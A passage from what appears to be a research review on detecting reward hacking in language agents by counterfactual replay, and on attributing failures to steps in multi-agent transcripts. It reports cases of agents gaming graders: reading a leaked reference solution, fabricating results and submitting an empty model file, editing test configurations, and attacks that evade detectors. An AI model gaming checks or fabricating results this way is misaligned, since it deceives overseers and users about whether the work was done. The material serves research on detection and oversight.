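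A second evaluation could also be used during training. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses a different counterfactual. It forecasts the policy an agent would have if it learned from a particular experience and the policy it would have if it didn't, then compares their scores under an evaluator. In one grid world, the agent could exploit a tile worth 5 points, and the forecast policy that had learned from the exploit scored lower than the one that had not. Agents trained this way performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The environments were small, and the method depends on an evaluator that does not already score the exploit highly.

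### Does CVT-RL reduce exploitation?

Meng's *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* (June 2026) reports that CVT-RL, a method that uses replay credit, reduced hacking. The paper is an earlier version of the work by Meng and colleagues. CVT-RL estimates a step's contribution by deleting the step, substituting another action or other evidence, or altering a tool's output. A frozen copy of the agent then continues the episode. Across question answering, simulated households, science tasks and web tools, the measured hacking rate fell from 7.2% to 3.9%. Human reviewers estimated 4.6% for CVT-RL and 8.1% for a comparison method with the same information. Attacks designed to evade the detector raised CVT-RL's rate to 7.1%.

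Replay credit plausibly helps against one type of hacking. Some training methods reward steps that look like searching or checking, so an agent can earn credit for searches and checks that accomplish nothing. Replay gives a check no credit if deleting it never changes the outcome. But a configuration edit does change the outcome, so replay gives it full credit unless something else penalizes it.

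CVT-RL does have something else. It penalizes unsupported claims, skipped verification, tampering with tools and unsafe calls, so the fall in hacking may come from the penalties and not from the replays. The rewritten paper by Meng and colleagues reports no hacking rate, but it does separate the two ingredients for a related measure, the percentage of the agent's claims that the evidence doesn't support:

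| | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary credit | 17.3 | 9.6 |
| Replay credit | 14.1 | 6.3 |

On average, the penalties lowered the rate by 7.7 points and replay credit lowered it by 3.3, so replay probably helped. The penalties' larger effect is unsurprising, since one of them applied directly to unsupported claims.

CVT-RL also has a validity gate meant to keep invalid interventions out of the credit. In the rewritten version, an alternative action must fit the tool's format and use identifiers that exist, and the check does not use the reward that follows. If two attempts to find a replacement fail, the agent abstains from answering instead. This keeps broken re-runs from distorting the credit, but an edit that disables a test would still pass, because "valid" means only that the tool can execute the action.

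The rewritten method no longer trains on edited evidence and uses it only to test the finished agent. The method normally chooses an alternative action independently of the action it replaces. When the researchers let the choice depend on the replaced action, the score fell from 36.8% to 35.3%.

### Testbeds with known exploits

To find out how well replay detects exploits, researchers need episodes in which they already know the exploit, and environments that they can restore. Several recent testbeds supply part of this:

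| Testbed | Contents | Does it identify the exploit step? | Could an experimenter restore a state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack-Verifiable TextArena | Text games with planted exploits | Yes, by rule | Probably, at least in single-player games |
| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench | 89 terminal tasks, 2,225 episodes | Yes, for access to planted files | Probably, by rebuilding the container and repeating the commands |
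| Terminal-Wrench | 331 exploitable environments, 3,632 exploit episodes | No, it labels whole episodes | Probably, from the environments |
| Reward Hacking Benchmark | Multi-step data and programming tasks | Mostly, from logs of commands and files | Probably, by repeating the commands from the same seed |
| TRACE | 517 synthetic transcripts | No, it labels whole transcripts | No, because the tools were simulated |

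"Probably" means that the materials seem sufficient, but someone would still have to check the replay fidelity.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) plants exploits in games such as Wordle. The agent gets a simulated file system that might contain the answer or source code with a useful bug. Every action passes through a wrapper, which records the action that triggers the exploit. In one experiment, agents played ten games in a row and remembered the earlier ones. Once an agent had used the exploit, it almost always used it again. To replay such a game without the exploit, the experimenter would have to force a different action or return to a point before the agent discovered it.

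The Terminal Bench version uses realistic coding tasks and logs each access to the planted files. But a logged access doesn't show that the reward depended on it. In one task, Claude Opus 5 was trying to crack an archive's password and expected its word-list attack to take hours. It opened the reference solution, learned that a different setting would find short numeric passwords quickly, and used it. Replay could test whether it would have thought of this without the file. Roth and colleagues also looked at when agents first accessed the files in 160 episodes where the prompt contained a general warning about exploits. Half of these first accesses came in the first quarter of the episode, so live continuations would often have to repeat most of the work.

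Terminal-Wrench has more exploit episodes, but its agents were instructed to look for exploits, according to *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026). In one version of the data, a language model rewrote the agents' messages to remove references to those instructions. An experimenter should not continue an episode from the rewritten text, because the agent never had that history.

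Belenky and colleagues also delete actions one at a time, but only from the text that their detector reads, and measure how the detector's score changes. They don't execute anything, so this shows which actions the detector relies on, not which ones earned the reward. Their detector relied heavily on the agents' explanations. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random exploit episode above a random clean one, fell from 0.95 to 0.62 when they removed the explanations. Fixed-tail replay has an advantage here because the grader's response to a deleted command does not depend on how the agent justified it.

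The Reward Hacking Benchmark may be the easiest starting point. Its tasks have fixed seeds and no network access, and it logs every command and file access. It also scores correctness separately from exploitation, so it provides the second grader for some exploits. In one episode, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the submission checker and saw that it only checked for three numbers and a model file. The agent made up the numbers and submitted an empty file. The checker accepted this, but recomputing the results on hidden data exposed it.

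TRACE is useful for testing how well exploits can be detected by reading transcripts, but it can't be used to test replay because its tool use is simulated, so there is no machine state to restore. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, had a coding agent write the transcripts, and human reviewers checked them. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 63% at detecting exploits when it could compare several transcripts and 45% when it read them one at a time.

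### The missing experiment

None of these studies takes real episodes with known exploits, removes the exploit step, executes the rest and compares the rewards. Thaman comes closest, by closing off several exploits and rerunning the tasks from the beginning. The exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, and task success did not fall. This suggests that agents could often have succeeded honestly, but it doesn't show whether any particular rewarded episode depended on its exploit.

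The missing experiment looks feasible. Researchers could take rewarded episodes from the Reward Hacking Benchmark, some with a logged exploit and some without, and rerun the recorded commands from the original seed. After checking that unedited reruns reproduce the reward, they would replace candidate steps one at a time, without knowing which one the log had flagged, and score the results with both the task's visible checker and the hidden recomputation. For leaked answers, they would replace the contents of the file containing the answers instead of the step.

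The main result would be how often replay identifies the logged exploit, compared with a language model that reads the same transcripts. The honest episodes would give replay's false alarm rate. Thirty exploit episodes would give a rough first estimate of the detection rate. If replay found the exploit in 24 of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 61% to 92%.

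## How does replay relate to finding the failing step in multi-agent transcripts?

Nobody seems to have run that experiment on exploits yet, but there is a lot of work on a related problem called failure attribution. The task is to name the step where a failed episode went wrong and, when several agents worked together, the agent responsible. Researchers usually define the failing step in terms of a replay, although most methods only read the transcript.

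### What counts as the decisive step?

Here is an invented failure. A user asks a team of agents for a company's total sales in 2025:

1. The planner asks for the 2024 sales file.
2. The researcher fetches it.
3. The analyst adds up the figures correctly.
4. The checker approves the total without comparing it with the user's question.
5. The planner submits the total, which is wrong.

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025 that much later work builds on, asks for the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write this roughly as

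**decisive step = min { i : the episode succeeds if step i is corrected }**

where the later steps can change in response to the correction. Correcting step 1, 2 or 4 would probably have saved this episode. Step 1 is the earliest, so the planner gets the blame.

Other benchmarks define the decisive step differently. TraceElephant, introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake and misses it, that agent is responsible, because the team could still have recovered until then. By this rule, the decisive step is step 4, and the checker is responsible.

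Neither rule specifies what counts as a "correction". A good enough replacement action can make an episode succeed from almost any step. At step 3, for example, the analyst could have noticed the wrong year and fetched the right file. The definition also assumes that a corrected episode either succeeds or fails, whereas a live agent only has some chance of success. If a correction raises that chance from 10% to 60%, someone has to decide whether the increase is large enough to call the step decisive.

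A replay could measure that change, but most methods have a language model estimate it. Liao and colleagues trace how errors spread through the transcript, select up to four suspects, and ask a model whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure. They call this counterfactual verification and state that it doesn't replay the environment. The experts who labelled the Who&When benchmark also relied on judgement. A high score on it therefore means that a method agrees with the experts' unchecked judgements about what would have happened.

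### How well do models find the labelled step?

The best method in the original Who&When study identified the failing step in about 14% of cases. The benchmark has 184 failures in two parts, one from hand-crafted agent systems and one from algorithm-generated ones. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) lists best published results of 28% and 52% on these parts. Liao and colleagues report improving on the previous best they knew of by 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points.

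*Who&When Pro* (2026) is much larger, with 12,326 failures made by inserting errors into successful episodes. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested three models on 311 of these failures, all from an agent that plays text games. GPT-4.1 found the inserted error in 58.8% of episodes, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%.

TraceElephant contains 220 naturally occurring failures from two multi-agent systems and one coding agent. Who&When records only what each agent wrote, but TraceElephant also records the instructions and messages each agent received, and supplies an environment for running the system again. An agent that could search the full record named the right step in 30.3% of cases and the right agent in 65.9%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, its accuracy on steps fell to 17%.

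These percentages aren't comparable, because the failures, labels and models all differ. Experts also disagree about natural failures. When TraceElephant's annotators worked independently, their agreement on steps was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so even an ideal method probably wouldn't match every label.

### High scores without a diagnosis

Naagarajan and Streif studied failures from τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers and a program checks the final database. They tried a rule that always picks the last step as the failing one. It matched the label in 96% of retail failures and 88% of airline failures by a small Llama model, and in 67% of airline failures by a larger one. None of the other methods they tested did as well on these three sets.

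The rule works because of how the researchers labelled the failures. In most of them, the agent took no harmful action but stopped too early, often by handing the customer over to a human. Since no recorded action was the mistake, the researchers by convention labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end.

Naagarajan and Streif used replay to see how many failures contain a more definite mistake. After each change the agent made to the database, they checked whether the correct actions could still produce the required final state. The first change that made this impossible was the decisive step. Only 66 of 596 failures by the small Llama model had one. When the researchers scored only failures with a decisive step, rules that pick a step by its position did little better than guessing.

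The share of failures with such a step varies widely. It was 36.4% for the small model's airline failures, 2.3% for its retail failures, and 87.4% for GPT-4.1's failures on telephone-support tasks from a newer version of the benchmark. A benchmark that requires one decisive step for every failure will therefore contain many labels that are only conventions, at least on tasks where agents tend to give up.

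*ReplayRCA* describes the 67–96% range as applying to existing benchmarks, which is too broad. On the two parts of Who&When, the best rules based only on position were right 12% and 16% of the time, far below the best published methods, so those methods must be using some information from the text.

They may not get an understanding of the failure from it, though. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-based classifier to pick the inserted error in *Who&When Pro*. It looked at each step separately, so it could not detect, for example, that an agent had declared a book ready to be placed before finding it. It still picked correctly in all 311 text-game episodes and in 95.2% of episodes from a second system, so the inserted errors evidently have a recognizable style.

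The text-game episodes contain an even simpler clue. The agent's written reasoning stops after the inserted error, because the software that continued the episode recorded no reasoning. Picking the last step with reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. Small models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models lost 31 to 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on the labels, lost at most 9.

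Natural failures contain fewer clues of this kind. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes inserted and natural errors, a word classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 50.3% of the labelled errors overall. But the classifier found 65.7% of the inserted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. Part of this contrast may be due to differences in the types of task between the two groups. Even so, a developer debugging real failures would probably be better off with GPT-4.1.

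### Why reading can point to the wrong step

A transcript contains both the steps and their consequences, and the consequences can draw attention away from the cause. He and colleagues tested this on their episodes in which an agent searches for the files to change. They gave the same judge the same instructions to find the step that mattered most, either with or without access to the steps after the one it was scoring.

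When the judge was shown the later steps, its choice moved later in 59 of 70 episodes and stayed the same in 10. The average shift was 0.54 of the episode's length. Two other judges showed similar shifts on a subset of 23 episodes. When shown the whole transcript, the first judge chose a step that opened or revealed one of the correct files 90% of the time, although only 41% of steps did so. If an early search led the agent to the right folder, the judge was more likely to credit the step where the agent opened the file.

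He and colleagues treat the shift as a bias, because the effect of a step given the history before it does not depend on whether a judge sees later steps. But seeing later steps could also help a judge, since an error message at step 20 may reveal what a command at step 5 broke. The experiment shows that the verdict depends heavily on what the judge sees, but it does not show which view gives the better answer.

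Replay could in principle have settled this, but the step effects were too weak to tell from chance, even with 1,901 continuations over 12.7 hours. About half of the estimates came from re-runs that did not vary. The task an episode came from explained 64% of the variation in how unpredictable the re-runs were, compared with about 20% expected by chance, while a step's position explained almost none. More re-runs would make the estimates more precise, but they would not reveal a decisive step in an episode that has none.

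Shen and colleagues also found that judges disagreed. Three models from different families named the same step in only 3 of 57 transcripts. The researchers had mixed in ten successful episodes among the 57, and the GPT-6 judges found a mistake in eight of these. The researchers then re-ran failed episodes from just before and just after some of the blamed steps. The agent's chance of success did not drop at 9 of 12 steps that a model had blamed, or at 5 of 10 that a human had blamed.

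This counts against the judges, but it does not show that all those verdicts were wrong. Suppose an agent misreads an instruction 95% of the time and would succeed 90% of the time if it read it correctly. Its chance of success is 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%, before that step and zero after the misreading. The drop is small, but correcting the step would raise the chance to 90%, so the step is decisive by the Who&When definition. Re-running the agent's own policy finds steps where its chance of success fell sharply, and can miss a mistake it nearly always makes. This is less likely to explain the results of Shen and colleagues, who chose tasks that the agent sometimes solved.

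### What do the methods that execute something use replay for?

Some methods use replay to label failing steps for training. *AgenTracer* (2026) combines counterfactual replay of failed episodes with deliberately inserted faults to make training data for a model with 8 billion parameters. On Who&When, this model beat much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, by up to 18.18%. Once trained, it can diagnose a new failure from the transcript without replaying the episode.

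*Who&When Pro* instead starts with a successful episode. Its software replays the beginning exactly, inserts one error and lets the agents continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps the episode only if the outcome changes from success to failure. This labels the failing step more clearly than a person reading a natural failure could, because everything before the inserted error came from an episode that succeeded.

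But one success followed by one failure can also be due to chance. If the agents would have failed 20% of the time from that point anyway, a harmless inserted "error" would still pass the filter 20% of the time. Replaying from the same point with the original action would show how often this happens.

Other methods use replay to test whether a suspected step caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe DoVer (2025), which edits a plan or message at a saved point and has the agents resume from there. *REFLECT* (2026) has a model diagnose the faulty step, replays the episode with a correction based on that diagnosis, and uses the result to revise it. On all four benchmarks tested, it found the labelled step more often than other methods using the same auditing model.

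Chen and colleagues measured how much such a test adds. Their agent first picked out suspect steps by reading the transcript, then re-ran the system from those steps with altered inputs. Accuracy in identifying the failing step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more of the 220 failures, and accuracy in identifying the responsible agent rose from 65.9% to 66.7%. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that each re-run continued for only three more steps. The gain may be small partly because this was often too short to show whether the task would succeed. Accuracy was also measured against experts' labels, so a replay that correctly showed an expert was wrong would count as an error.

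CausalFlow (2026) uses replay to find a repair. It replaces a step, looks for the smallest change that turns the failure into a success, and scores each step's responsibility for the failure. It executes the later steps where it can and predicts the outcome elsewhere. When the outcome is only predicted, the repair's success is still a guess, much like a judge's verdict.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no measurement of replay fidelity in any of the methods they discuss, including DoVer, *REFLECT*, CausalFlow and *Who&When Pro*. Testing a repair also requires a control that keeps the original action, because re-running alone can fix some failures. In *Repair or Resample?*, re-running without any guidance fixed 6.90% of the failures in the dataset.

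### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it works

*ReplayRCA*, from October 2026, avoids labels and gives a diagnosis credit only if it makes the agent succeed. Its tasks are set in the simulated back office of an online shop. In one type, the agent must find the current policy among outdated ones and deduct earlier refunds to work out what compensation a customer is owed. A program checks whether the final refunds, cancellations, stock levels and emails are exactly right.

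The agents in these tasks were small models, which the paper calls workers. To exclude failures that were just bad luck, the researchers kept a failure only if the worker failed at least two of three attempts at the task and recovered in at most one of five replays from its first irreversible action. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps each.

A diagnosing model then receives the whole transcript and is told that the episode failed, but not why. It names one step and one replacement action. The software restores the shop to the moment before that step, executes the replacement and lets the same worker continue. It does this five times. As a control, called the paired placebo, it does the same with the worker's original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates. The software discards or shortens free text in the replacement action so that the diagnosing model can't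 use it to pass instructions to the worker.

These are the results for five of the 13 models tested, as percentages of re-runs that succeeded. The last row is a check in which the software picks a random step and replays the original action in both arms:

| Diagnosing model | With the replacement action | With the original action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 (best) | 55.8 | 4.5 | +51.3 |
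| Kimi K3 | 53.5 | 5.1 | +48.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.7 | 6.8 | +42.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.7 | 11.6 | +36.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (lowest) | 34.5 | 2.2 | +32.3 |
| None (random step) | 27.7 | 28.3 | −0.6 |

The last row shows why the control is necessary. The worker succeeded in 27.7% of re-runs even though nobody had corrected anything. A random step often comes before the mistake, so the worker probably got another chance to avoid it. At the steps the models chose, replaying the original action usually repeated the mistake, and the worker rarely recovered. Without the control, choosing random steps and changing nothing would have looked nearly as good as Claude Haiku 5.5's diagnoses.

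The order of the models means little, because none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction. The interval for Grok 4.7 ran from 40 to 63 points. The researchers estimate that it would take about 84 failures to distinguish two models that differ by 10 points. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. At the highest setting, Claude Haiku 5.5 improved by 15.2 points, which would have put it fourth.

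The effects in *ReplayRCA* are large, unlike those that He and colleagues measured. He and colleagues sampled points in ordinary episodes and used replacement actions that the agent might plausibly have taken. *ReplayRCA* instead selected failures from which the worker rarely recovered, then had strong models look for the best correction.

In one 44-step episode, the worker should have emailed the customer certain information, but the email was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models replaced the email at step 43, and the worker then succeeded in four or five of five re-runs, compared with one of five in the control. Two models instead had the worker look up an order at step 34, which led to three successes. Another model had it look up a different order at that step, which led to one success. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the outcome worse by changing a refund amount at step 42. All five re-runs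 failed, while three of five succeeded with the original refund.

For five of the 62 failures, no model repaired the episode in any re-run, perhaps because those episodes contained several independent mistakes that a single correction could not fix.

### Does agreement with a label predict a good repair?

*ReplayRCA* also ranked the models in the traditional way, by how often each one agreed with a label. The label for each failure was the step that the other models chose most often. GPT-6 Astra came first, agreeing on 87% of the failures, and Grok 4.7 came third. The correlation between this ranking and the ranking by repair was 0.43.

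That match is weak but uncertain. With 13 models, a correlation of 0.43 is compatible with anything from about −0.2 to 0.8. The repair ranking is also unstable, since rankings from two halves of the failures had a correlation of only 0.47. The label was a consensus of models, and expert labels might do better or worse. Individual diagnoses suggest that the consensus contained useful information, because corrections at the consensus step raised success by 48.1 points on average, compared with 30.5 for corrections elsewhere.

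The last-step shortcut fails under this kind of scoring. When the researchers forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change the final step of every episode, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1. The model could still repair many failures because some episodes lacked only a final action. A rule that always names the last step without proposing a useful action would not repair any.

Diagnosing a failure afterwards may also differ from preventing it. In a second test, a supervising model watched each episode as it unfolded, without knowing whether it would fail, and could replace one action just before the worker did something irreversible. On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol's effect fell from 45.2 points to 30.6. It tended to step in early and have the worker read something, after which the worker could still make the mistake. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two tests.

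All of these results come from one simulated shop, and 41 of the 62 failures came from one worker, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A stronger worker produced no usable failures in 210 attempts, so it is unclear whether stronger agents' failures are as easy to repair.

### Repairing a failure and explaining a reward

A successful repair does not show that the chosen step caused the failure. *ReplayRCA* gives the example of a worker that skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the worker read the policy or correcting the refund would each repair the episode and earn full credit. Step 5 better explains why the worker got it wrong, but correcting step 40 is enough if the only goal is to give the customer the right amount.

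The repair can even come at a step where the agent did nothing wrong. In the sales example, the analyst added the figures correctly at step 3. Replacing the addition with a request for the 2025 file might still save the episode, but nobody would say the addition caused the failure.

Many failures also have no bad action to remove, because the agent left something out. In *ReplayRCA*, 419 of the repairs made the worker read something it had skipped, and these raised success by 41.1 points on average. Deleting the recorded actions one at a time would not have found these repairs, because each repair adds an action the worker did not take.

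When an episode is rewarded for an exploit, there is no failure to repair, so the experimenter instead looks for a change that removes the reward. A destructive command at almost any step would remove it, but that wouldn't show that the reward depended on the original action. The replacement action therefore has to be as harmless as possible, unlike a repair, which should help the episode succeed as much as possible.

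A stricter grader would not turn one problem into the other. In the running example of the coding agent, the hidden tests show that the bug is only partly fixed, so the episode now counts as a failure. Failure attribution would blame step 3, the partial fix, because replacing it with a complete fix would make the hidden tests pass. Removing the configuration edit at step 4 would leave the hidden-test score at 0.6, still a failure, so the method would miss that edit even though it is the reason the episode earned a reward.

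A judge that reads transcripts could still help with exploits by suggesting which steps to replay, but its training might limit how well it does this. A model that has learned to recognize the style of inserted errors, or that tends to name the point where an agent gave up, has learned little about how to spot an edit to a test configuration.

### Dividing a reward among several agents

Working out how much each agent contributed to a team's reward is closer to counterfactual replay than to failure attribution. C3, a 2026 method for assigning credit in teams of language-model agents, holds the transcript fixed and resamples one agent's message. The resulting difference in reward reflects the effect of that message in its context, so the agent gets no credit or blame for what the others had already written.

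Suppose a planner writes a plan, a solver uses it to answer a question, and the answer earns a reward of 1. When the solver answers again with the same plan, it succeeds 80% of the time. The experimenter then samples four new plans from the same starting point, and the solver's success rates with them are 80%, 20%, 30% and 30%, an average of 40%. The planner's credit is the success rate with its original plan minus this average, or 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The solver's credit is the reward it earned minus its success rate with the original plan, or 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The two credits add up to 0.6, which is the team's reward of 1 minus its average of 0.4.

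If the plan had been poor, with a success rate of only 10%, and the answer had failed, the planner would have gotten 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 and the solver 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. Most of the blame would have gone to the planner, whereas a method that gave every agent the team's reward would penalize both equally. Splitting credit by changes in the success rate depends on who acts first, as it does with the steps of a single agent.

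Holding the transcript fixed restores the whole situation only if the agents did nothing but exchange text.

Re-drawing from an agent's own policy also misses a careless agent, just as it misses one that cheats by habit. If the checker in the sales example approves everything, a new draw at step 4 is another approval, so the reward stays the same and the checker gets no blame. Under TraceElephant's rule, the checker would be responsible, because catching the mistake was its job.
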